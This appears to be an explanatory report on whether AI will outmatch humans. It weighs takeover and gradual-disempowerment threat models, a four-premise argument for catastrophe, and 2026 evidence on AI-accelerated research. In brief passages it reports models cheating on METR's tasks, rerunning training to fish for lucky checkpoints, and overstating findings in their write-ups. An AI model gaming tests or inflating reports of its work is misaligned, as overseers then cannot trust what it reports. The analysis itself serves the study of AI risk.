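# Whether AI will outmatch humans, and whether some AI systems would side with humans against others

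## The two questions and the terms they use

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rest on the claim that AI systems will become more capable than people, that this will give them power, and that nobody will be able to stop them if they use it against people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this worry in his influential book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 largely so that he could speak freely about such dangers. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reviewed the debate and found that both sides used words such as "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely, sometimes as synonyms.

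Comparing the strength of AI and humans raises two questions, whether AI will outmatch people and whether people would have to face it alone. AI systems come from rival companies, do different work and may end up with different goals, so some might side with humans in a conflict with the rest. Both answers depend heavily on what "more able" and "power" mean.

### Capability, intelligence and power

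*Capability* is how well a system performs tasks that need thought, measured task by task. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds "in specific conditions", which matters because a system that does well in a test can still do badly in practical use.

*Intelligence* is a more difficult term. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. It suits researchers who want to measure people, animals and machines on one scale. But it makes the claim that intelligence brings power true by definition, so the claim tells us nothing about AI. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel gave much the same definition in conversation, his companion asked whether Donald Trump must then be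 the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded in *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) that, by that standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of mental abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and explicitly not for "achieving objectives". This sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether the most intelligent party wins. It also distinguishes intelligence from capability at a single task. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any mathematician but has little or no intelligence. A *superintelligence* would be an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Some people object that intelligence has too many dimensions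 for such a ranking. Carlsmith replies that houses have many dimensions too, and a mansion can still be a better place to live than a shack.

*Power* is the ability to bring about what one wants, even against resistance. The best surgeon in a hospital may have less power than the administrator who decides whether the operating theatre opens. Patel thinks this is typical, because power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

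To *outmatch* someone is to be able to defeat them in an open conflict or a long competition. This requires more than having some power over them, and much more than outscoring them on tests. A small trade union that wins a pay rise has some power over the employer, but the employer may still outmatch the union if a strike would ruin the union long before it hurt the employer.

### Copies, agents and the loss of control

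A *copy* is one running instance of an AI model. All copies of a model share the same parameters, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, and ask whether the house then contains one AI actor or eighteen.

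An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight, using tools, acting on the web or handing parts of the job to other agents. For example, a system acts as an agent if it finds the right address for a letter of complaint, sends the letter and disputes the company's reply, but a chatbot that only drafts the letter for you to send does not.

A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it should be serving. It may be very competent, like a taxi driver who takes the long way round to run up the fare rather than one who gets lost. A "goal" here need only be an outcome that a system's choices reliably tend towards. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that dangerous behaviour requires neither consciousness nor hostility.

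People could lose control to AI in two ways. In a *takeover*, AI systems seize control of the future from people against their will. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step, without any seizure of control, because they hand over work and decisions. Similarly, the partners in a family firm can vote its founder out at one meeting, or she can lose the firm over fifteen years by letting the managers sign the cheques, then choose the suppliers, then pick their own successors. Takeover is the older worry, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats the gradual scenarios as a recent alternative to it.

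The term "disempowerment" comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which calls people disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In its scenario, firms and governments replace people because AI does the work better or more cheaply, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them. This can happen without AI systems conspiring. In the milder version people stay rich but lose their relative influence over the economy, while in the severe version they struggle to meet basic needs. Handing over work does not by itself disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki draw the line at the point where people have permanently lost any realistic way of taking the decisions back.

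### Three comparisons

"AI is better than humans" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, mentions all three in a long list of gaps in the argument for existential risk ("x-risk").

The simplest comparison is between one AI and one person, as in exams and games. An AI can win such a contest without threatening anyone's control, because one person working alone controls little. Carlsmith notes that the powerful human actors are groups with access to technology, such as countries and companies.

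People also use AI, so a fairer comparison is between an AI and people with the best AI tools of the day. Grace gives the example of making pictures. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022 who had an image generator. Better tools make the human side stronger, but only if they do what their users ask. Image generators raise little doubt about this, but an agent with its own goals might not be loyal to its users. If people rely on such agents, whether AI will outmatch humans depends partly on whether some AI systems would side with humans.

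Finally, one can compare all AI systems together with all of human society, including its governments, armies, factories and accumulated knowledge. The number of systems then matters as well as how capable each one is. Grace supposes that if all AI systems together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, and that if they matched a million present-day civilisations, they probably could. Between those extremes, much depends on how much of the systems' thinking serves their own ends rather than the tasks people set. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a future in which millions of AI systems no cleverer than people run large parts of the economy and its weapons, and argue that these systems could threaten humanity without being superintelligent.

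The question of whether AI could take over is about this society-wide contest, so a test of one AI against one expert provides only indirect evidence.

### The argument in four premises

With the terms fixed, the argument for catastrophe runs as follows.

1. AI will exceed human capability.
2. Greater capability brings greater power.
3. AI systems will use that power against human interests.
4. No other party, including other AI systems, will be both strong enough and willing to stop them.

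If all four premises hold, people lose control of the future. Each premise needs its own evidence. For example, an AI proving a famous theorem supports premise 1 but has no bearing on premise 2. The comparison also matters, because premise 1 is easiest to defend for one AI against one person, while premise 4 makes sense only for society as a whole.

This report assumes, for the sake of argument, that premise 3 is true, because whether training produces AI systems with harmful goals is a large subject in itself, and who would win matters only if there is a conflict. Premise 3 is better read as a claim that some AI systems, including some of the most capable, will work against people than as a claim that all of them will. The broader claim would rule out from the start an AI that shares human goals, while the narrower one leaves open what the other systems will do.

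The possibility of AI allies bears on premise 4. An AI might side with people because it shares their goals, has made an agreement with them, or wants to hold back a rival. For such an AI to make premise 4 false, it must be both willing to help and powerful enough to affect the outcome.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun reasons along these lines. He expects each person to have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and expects the assistant to block the attempt much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting *decisive lead*, an advantage large enough for one party to defeat all the others combined. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to help extract this reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They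 found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 of them optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Speakers on opposite sides disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, but rarely about present facts. The guests of one podcast may not be typical of the field, but premises 1, 2 and 4 are also claims about the future or about causes, and two people who reject the conclusion may be rejecting different premises.

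Other writers divide the argument differently. Carlsmith uses six premises, two of which are that people will be able to build the relevant systems and that they will have strong incentives to do so. He defines "advanced capability" as beating the best humans at tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion, which builds much of premise 2 into premise 1. He multiplied his rough probabilities to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and later raised this to more than 10%. Cappelen and colleagues use only two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They list four ways humanity might survive: science might stall, people might ban the research, the AI systems' goals might turn out to be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. AI could presumably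 help with the detecting, but in none of the four does one AI system stop another for reasons of its own.

Grace's reconstruction has three steps. If people build AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. If it is goal-directed, the outcome it aims for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. And if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it. The steps about goals correspond to premise 3, and premise 1 appears only as a condition. The last step combines premises 2 and 4, which makes it easy to miss that they are separate claims. Even if each AI system were more powerful than any person or company, their opponents might together be able to stop them.

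Grace then describes a fast and a slow version of that last step. AI systems might destroy humanity rapidly, through extraordinary skill at designing technology and scheming, or through a cycle in which AI builds better AI. Or they might accumulate power and resources slowly, because their greater intelligence makes both easier to get. The slow version is close to gradual disempowerment, but it involves AI systems with bad goals, which the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues does not require. The difference in speed matters for premise 4. An ally could help against a rapid attack only if it were already in place and strong enough to matter. If the process took decades, people would have time to notice it, strike bargains and play one AI system off against another, but the AI systems would also have time to bargain among themselves.

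## Whether AI will exceed human ability

Machines surpassed people at many individual tasks long ago, and few doubt that they will surpass us at more. Premise 1 is the broader claim that AI will outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, or at least at those that would matter in a conflict. By late 2026, AI had overtaken the best humans in parts of mathematics and could finish some very large programming jobs in days. It still performed badly at research that required it to decide for itself what was worth trying. Much of the disagreement is about how long that weakness will last.

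### Why human ability is not an upper limit

Human brains run on about as much power as a dim light bulb, have to fit through a birth canal, and evolved in conditions that did not require algebra, so it would be a strange coincidence if they were the best thinkers possible. Grace calls the room for improvement above the human level *headroom*. She guesses that there is a lot of it, though she does not think this is obvious, and she expects it especially where people use clumsy methods. For example, we can hold only a few digits in our heads at once, so someone could have predicted before the first calculator that machines would beat us at arithmetic. Grace also notices that she seems to use her intuitions about water when she thinks about macroeconomics. A system that did not have to borrow its methods like this might do far better.

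Speed is an advantage even for a system that thinks no better than we do. OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 would run at 750 tokens a second on chips from the company Cerebras, as the blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-5.6*. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 500 words a second, or a full-length novel in about three minutes. On a task limited only by thinking time, a system no cleverer than a good analyst would finish far sooner than the analyst. It would gain much less on work limited by slow physical processes, such as a drug trial whose patients must take the medicine for a year.

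Once a company has trained a model, it can run many copies at once without training each one, whereas a second surgeon takes as long to train as the first. This multiplies the amount of cognitive work that can be done without making any single copy smarter.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check an argument step by step. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations from the Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

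Theoretical computer science had its turn the same month. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Benchmarks moved just as fast. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

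Grace explains in a footnote why mathematics can make AI look further ahead of humanity than it is. If several people can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10, then humanity as a whole cannot solve a 10 either. The first AI that can do so has overtaken all of society while being only slightly better than the best mathematician. Most large undertakings are different, because the work of many people adds up. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help.

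METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of programming tasks that AI can handle. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) reports that the time horizon grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours by the spring of 2026. That is more than ten doublings in roughly four years, though a 50% success rate would be too low for a human employee.

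By June the measure was becoming unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of that model, cheated so often that METR could not settle on a figure. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the tasks on which it cheated gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement.

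Completed projects are less precise evidence but harder to dispute. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, the programmer Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

In most of these cases a computer can check the result. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, a benchmark has an answer key, and a translated program should behave like the original. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes, during training and in use. A fairer test of premise 1 would include work with no such check.

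### Research without an answer key

Epoch AI ran one such test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The group asked two AI models to invent a new way of training language models, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen that method. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

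GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. By a generous count, it achieved 35%, but its technique made training much slower, and the improvement seems to have come from methods it had already learned. Claude Fable 5 achieved a negligible 2%, according to the full report (Owen, 2026). Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also overstated their findings in their write-ups.

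Newer models that probably had the human paper in their training data did better but still fell short of it, so carrying out the idea was hard, as well as having it. However, this was one invention in one area of the field, and most human researchers given the same assignment would presumably not have matched a successful published method either.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a broader task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in the kind of data fed to a model. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the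 other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, since 9 of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

The agents lacked judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, much like those of the human authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of small, weak experiments. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half their money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

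Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them harsher. But the faults were clear, and nearly all of them appeared again in a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Companies have since released better models, which is a stronger reason for caution, but those models have not closed the gap everywhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave real tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capability index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

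### AI that improves AI

The argument that premise 1 will come true soon depends mostly on a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much faster each improvement makes research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement makes research run 1.5 times as fast. If each one also needs twice as much work as the last because the easy ideas are gone, the second takes 12 × 2 ÷ 1.5 = 16 months and the third about 21. Progress slows even though AI is contributing more and more to it. If each improvement instead needs only 1.2 times as much work as the last, the steps take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7. On paper, the total stays under 60 months however many steps there are, which is the arithmetic behind talk of an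 "intelligence explosion".

Bottlenecks can also stop the loop. If researchers spend a third of their time waiting for experiments to run, even infinitely fast thinking would only triple the pace of research, until someone found a way to need fewer experiments or get more chips.

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

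These numbers are uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI is strongest, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

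Employees gave much higher figures, with some saying in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these figures little weight, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who finishes a day's work in an hour may then have to wait a week for access to chips.

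Even if the doubling is real, it is not yet an explosion. A company whose pace doubled once would reach the same point sooner, but an explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

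People also still do the parts of the work that seem to matter most. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives examples of this division of labour. An AI system rewrote low-level code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and beat the best human versions by more than 15%. The experts who set the task thought its strategy was similar to the best humans' "but executed better". In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people came up with some of the deeper ideas, including a new training method that cut the time by 21%. If AI mainly makes improvements that are already within reach,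 it will make them quickly and then slow down, unless it also learns to open up new lines of research.

AI might learn to do good research sooner than its failures suggest. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as human experts, although they buried the serious ones among trivial complaints. If AI can reliably recognise good research, companies can use its verdicts to train systems that produce it, much as they already use Lean to train systems that prove theorems. However, both papers in the experiment were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewers were recognising quality or would have rejected any paper.

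### Forecasts

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think an earlier milestone, a *superhuman AI researcher*, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. The milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI.

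Lifland and colleagues' biggest single source was METR's assessment, which they calculate implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. They stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on things employees cannot produce by working faster, such as computing power.

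They then extended the trend in several ways. A method based on *research taste*, the skill of choosing which ideas to pursue, gives a date for the superhuman researcher before the end of 2027. Another, which extends the productivity gains that employees report, gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the typical date was February 2027.

The rough agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures about itself. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.4 than 1.9, several of the dates will move later together. The filtered model also tends to assume that AI already matched a typical researcher in research taste by September 2026. That fits poorly with the agents that abandoned their best ideas within ten hours, although those agents ran an older, public model.

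The group's dates have also moved a lot. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding and take over its own development. By the end of that year the group had moved its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought one member's date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and November's update made all the dates earlier again. A forecast date that shifts by years within months should not carry much weight, even though it is good to revise forecasts in response to evidence.

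Others are slightly more cautious about 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now treating a possibility as the baseline. This disagreement is smaller than the change in forecasts since 2023. Almost 3,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

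Premise 1 has no deadline, so a forecast that proved ten years too early would not refute it. Rejecting it requires a reason to think that AI will stall below the human level on tasks that matter, or that comparing AI with humans makes no sense.

### Objections about scales and limits

AI's record in 2026 gives some support to the objection that intelligence has too many dimensions to rank. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but also failed to make sensible use of a six-day deadline, and no single number can describe such uneven ability. But premise 1 does not need a single number. One can compare people and AI on each task separately, and if AI does better at designing experiments, writing software, planning campaigns and the other tasks, it does not matter whether the scores can be combined into one.

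The objection does show that AI is likely to overtake people unevenly. This matters because a long project can fail at its weakest step. An AI that did nine parts of a job brilliantly but could not do the tenth would still need a person for it, and that person might be hard to replace.

The limited room for improvement on some tasks is a more serious problem. No machine can beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, because perfect play leads to a draw and people can already play perfectly. Grace adds tasks in which people have already obtained most of the value. A superintelligence could design better forks, but if today's forks are 95% as good as a fork can be, people would barely notice the improvement.

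Other tasks leave AI little room to outperform people because they are too hard. Weather is chaotic, meaning small errors in measuring today's conditions quickly grow into large errors in the forecast. If the errors doubled every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend useful forecasts by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Grace therefore thinks AI probably cannot predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

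AI has even helped to establish one such limit. The best known method for multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers used to take about n^2.37 steps, and many researchers expected the minimum to be close to n^2. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method that takes about n^2.25 steps, and then a proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. AI improved on the human record by less than people had hoped was possible, and no amount of intelligence will reduce the number of steps further.

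Premise 1 depends on whether the tasks that matter in a conflict are like tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly, or like chess, which leaves room for much greater skill. Many seem to be like chess. Winning a contest only requires being better than the opponent, so more skill keeps helping long after it would have stopped improving a simple object such as a fork. This is true of finding weaknesses in software, negotiating and designing weapons, and quick thinking helps in each.

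AI's advantage in long-range planning is more doubtful. A scheme that depends on how thousands of people will react over several years may be hard to predict in the way the weather is. Grace imagines AI managing schemes only slightly more complicated than today's before uncertainty overwhelms its planning. Nobody knows where that limit is. If it is close to the human level, a superintelligence would be formidable at engineering and hacking but only moderately better than humans at conspiring.

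### People with AI tools

Grace argues that if tools improve as fast as agents do, agents might never gain a large advantage over people using the best tools of the day. She allows that agents could still have a small advantage, but this would put less pressure on people to hand things over to them and leave more time to respond.

Grace sees three advantages that an agent might keep over a person using tools. There may be no tool with the same ability, for example if training a system to be that capable always turns it into an agent. An agent can also fit every step to the final goal, whereas a tool that handles one part of a job lacks information about that goal. And an agent uses its own abilities more smoothly than a person uses a separate device. Grace thinks this last advantage matters mainly for quick, small decisions. For example, someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper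 groceries, but anyone choosing a mortgage has time to find a calculator.

The work on the Riemann hypothesis supports both sides. A person using an AI tool produced the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the result. A person who cannot follow the work cannot correct it. Alpöge could rely on Lean to check the proof, but someone who asks an AI for a military strategy or an economic policy has nothing comparable.

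For now the objection holds in open-ended research, where people contribute a sense of which questions are worth asking and when to abandon an approach. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues lacked this sense. METR likewise found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. But the objection holds only as long as people add something. Once an AI chooses research directions better than its user does, the user's choices slow the work without improving it, and the user is effectively an observer.

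### What has changed since 2022

When Grace published her list in 2022, she described how the world might look if each gap in the argument turned out to matter. She did not offer these scenarios as predictions, but some no longer match what has happened. In one, most demand is for systems like the early text and image generators, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about, and companies easily avoid building agents. Companies have since rushed to build them. *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report from the summer of 2026 that its internal use of agents, measured in tokens, had grown about 22-fold in six months. It also quotes the company's warning that such numbers do not measure research progress.

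In another of her scenarios, agents are much better than people with tools at fast-moving tasks, while tools do most of the large, one-off work such as advanced science. Mathematical work in 2026 has made the distinction between agents and tools less clear. Alpöge used Claude as a tool in that he chose the problem and the approach, but he said it "far outpaced" him near the end.

Other parts of her account have held up better. She imagined a golden age of science in which progress would be extremely fast only where thinking had been the main bottleneck, and she gave medicine as a field where it was not. AI has moved fastest in mathematics, where thinking is almost the only bottleneck. She also argued that employers would prefer people with simpler tools to somewhat more capable agents they could not trust. Owen and Bye reached much the same view after reading the inflated write-ups in their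 experiment. They concluded that an AI researcher loses much of its value if a person has to check everything it reports.

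## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Premise 2 says that if AI comes to outperform the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks, it will also have more power than people. Many writers treat this step as obvious. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the usual reasoning, which is that a superintelligence would be so far ahead in planning, memory and persuasion that it could probably foresee and counter any human attempt to control it. But people already differ a good deal in these abilities, and the most intelligent people are seldom in charge.

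### The trap in the definition

As the example of Stalin showed, premise 2 is true by definition if intelligence just means the ability to achieve one's goals. That definition also makes it much harder to tell whether an AI is intelligent, because proving a theorem does not show whether a system could achieve its goals when people resist.

A word can change its meaning partway through an argument, and the change is easy to miss. Doctors call someone fit if they have a strong heart, while evolutionary biologists call an animal fit if it leaves many descendants. Nobody confuses the two and concludes that marathon runners must have many children. But people make a similar mistake with "intelligent" when they infer from an AI's test scores that it is intelligent, and then from its intelligence that it will achieve its goals.

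Companies currently make AI smarter by training it on particular tasks that earn money, such as coding. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with power. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. He also thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us, because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what makes people powerful in real life. He does not deny that an AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have Donald Trump's skills and drives.

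If "intelligence" instead means Carlsmith's loose cluster of mental abilities, it is a real question whether having more of them makes anyone more powerful.

### Chimpanzees, leopards and gnats

The best-known argument for premise 2 compares us with chimpanzees. They are close relatives of ours and physically strong, but their survival depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. We seem to have this power over them because we are smarter. If so, an AI that exceeded our intelligence by as much as we exceed theirs would presumably decide our future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, used the comparison in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet.

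*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on an online forum, objects that the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards they live alongside, but they don't control the leopards, which sometimes kill them. Grace makes the same point with elephants and gnats. If every increase in intelligence brought more power, we would expect each species to dominate the less intelligent ones. Instead, humans are far ahead and there is little pattern among the rest, which looks more like a threshold that only humans have crossed.

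The obvious candidate to explain human power is the ability to build up knowledge over generations. One commenter on the post notes that *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and writing perhaps 5,000. Most of the growth in human power came late, without any comparable change in our brains. Another commenter summarises *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which describes isolated peoples who forgot how to make complex things such as boats after their numbers fell too low. They were presumably as intelligent as their grandparents but had too few people to learn from.

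Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, concludes that the analogy between the chimpanzee-human gap and the human-AI gap is deceptive. He argues that modern humans' lead over chimpanzees in understanding and technology reflects a step from zero to one, from not accumulating knowledge to accumulating it. AI could not repeat that step because humans already accumulate knowledge, though it might do so faster.

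This is a good reason not to expect AI to far surpass us just because we far surpass chimpanzees, but it does not rule out a different threshold. The post's commenters suggest a few, such as the ability to copy a trained mind in minutes. The post leaves open whether such a threshold exists, but finds no good reason to be, say, 90% confident that it does.

Intelligence also matters more in the cultural explanation than it first appears. Humans needed unusual brains to learn from one another reliably, whereas chimpanzees could not learn much from a library. Hunter-gatherers were preparing food with techniques they had learned from others long before anyone farmed. So intelligence was probably necessary for human power, but turning it into power took a very long time and a great many people.

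### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace imagines Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks and furniture sent to him from across the oceans. Bob benefits from the discoveries of everyone who lived between Alice's time and his own, and from much better coordination. Alice's people may occasionally meet other tribes to trade, while Bob has banks and instant messages. Bob's power comes mostly from intelligence, but almost entirely from that of other people.

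Alice and Bob live in different eras, so the example does not show how much intelligence helps within one era. To judge that, Grace compares geniuses with average people today and finds that the two groups live in much the same way. Someone twice as smart as anyone else could earn more and buy a larger share of the technology on sale to everyone, but would not have technology twice as good.

She thinks people forget this when they imagine that an AI slightly smarter than a person would soon have weapons slightly better than ours. No single person made our weapons. To outdo the Manhattan Project, an AI would have to match everyone who worked on it, so comparing the AI with one scientist understates the task by a factor of about a hundred thousand. In her view, a moderately superhuman system could greatly reduce the effort needed for one research project, but could not make human researchers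 obsolete in many fields at once.

An AI would also have difficulty keeping its discoveries to itself. Most people get technology by selling their work and buying what others have made, and Grace expects AI systems to be in a similar position. If a system invents a better battery for a company, the company sells the battery, and the system's opponents can buy it too. To gain a technology that nobody else had, a misaligned system would have to do much of its research in secret, using someone else's equipment and computing power.

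Unlike Alice, language models have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily beat people at using humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with each other. If she is right, the cultural objection changes the explanation of why AI would become powerful but does not make that outcome much less likely.

She sees some gaps in this. People also learn by copying habits and working beside others, and some knowledge exists mainly in objects. A factory's owner benefits from its builders' know-how without understanding it, and perhaps nobody ever wrote it down. A person's power also depends on whether others employ them, listen to them and let them own things, and people could refuse an AI all of this. The next section, on delegation, discusses how much of it they are already granting.

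### What a high IQ brings

If intelligence reliably brought power, more intelligent people should have noticeably more power. Grace finds the effect surprisingly small. She notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence.

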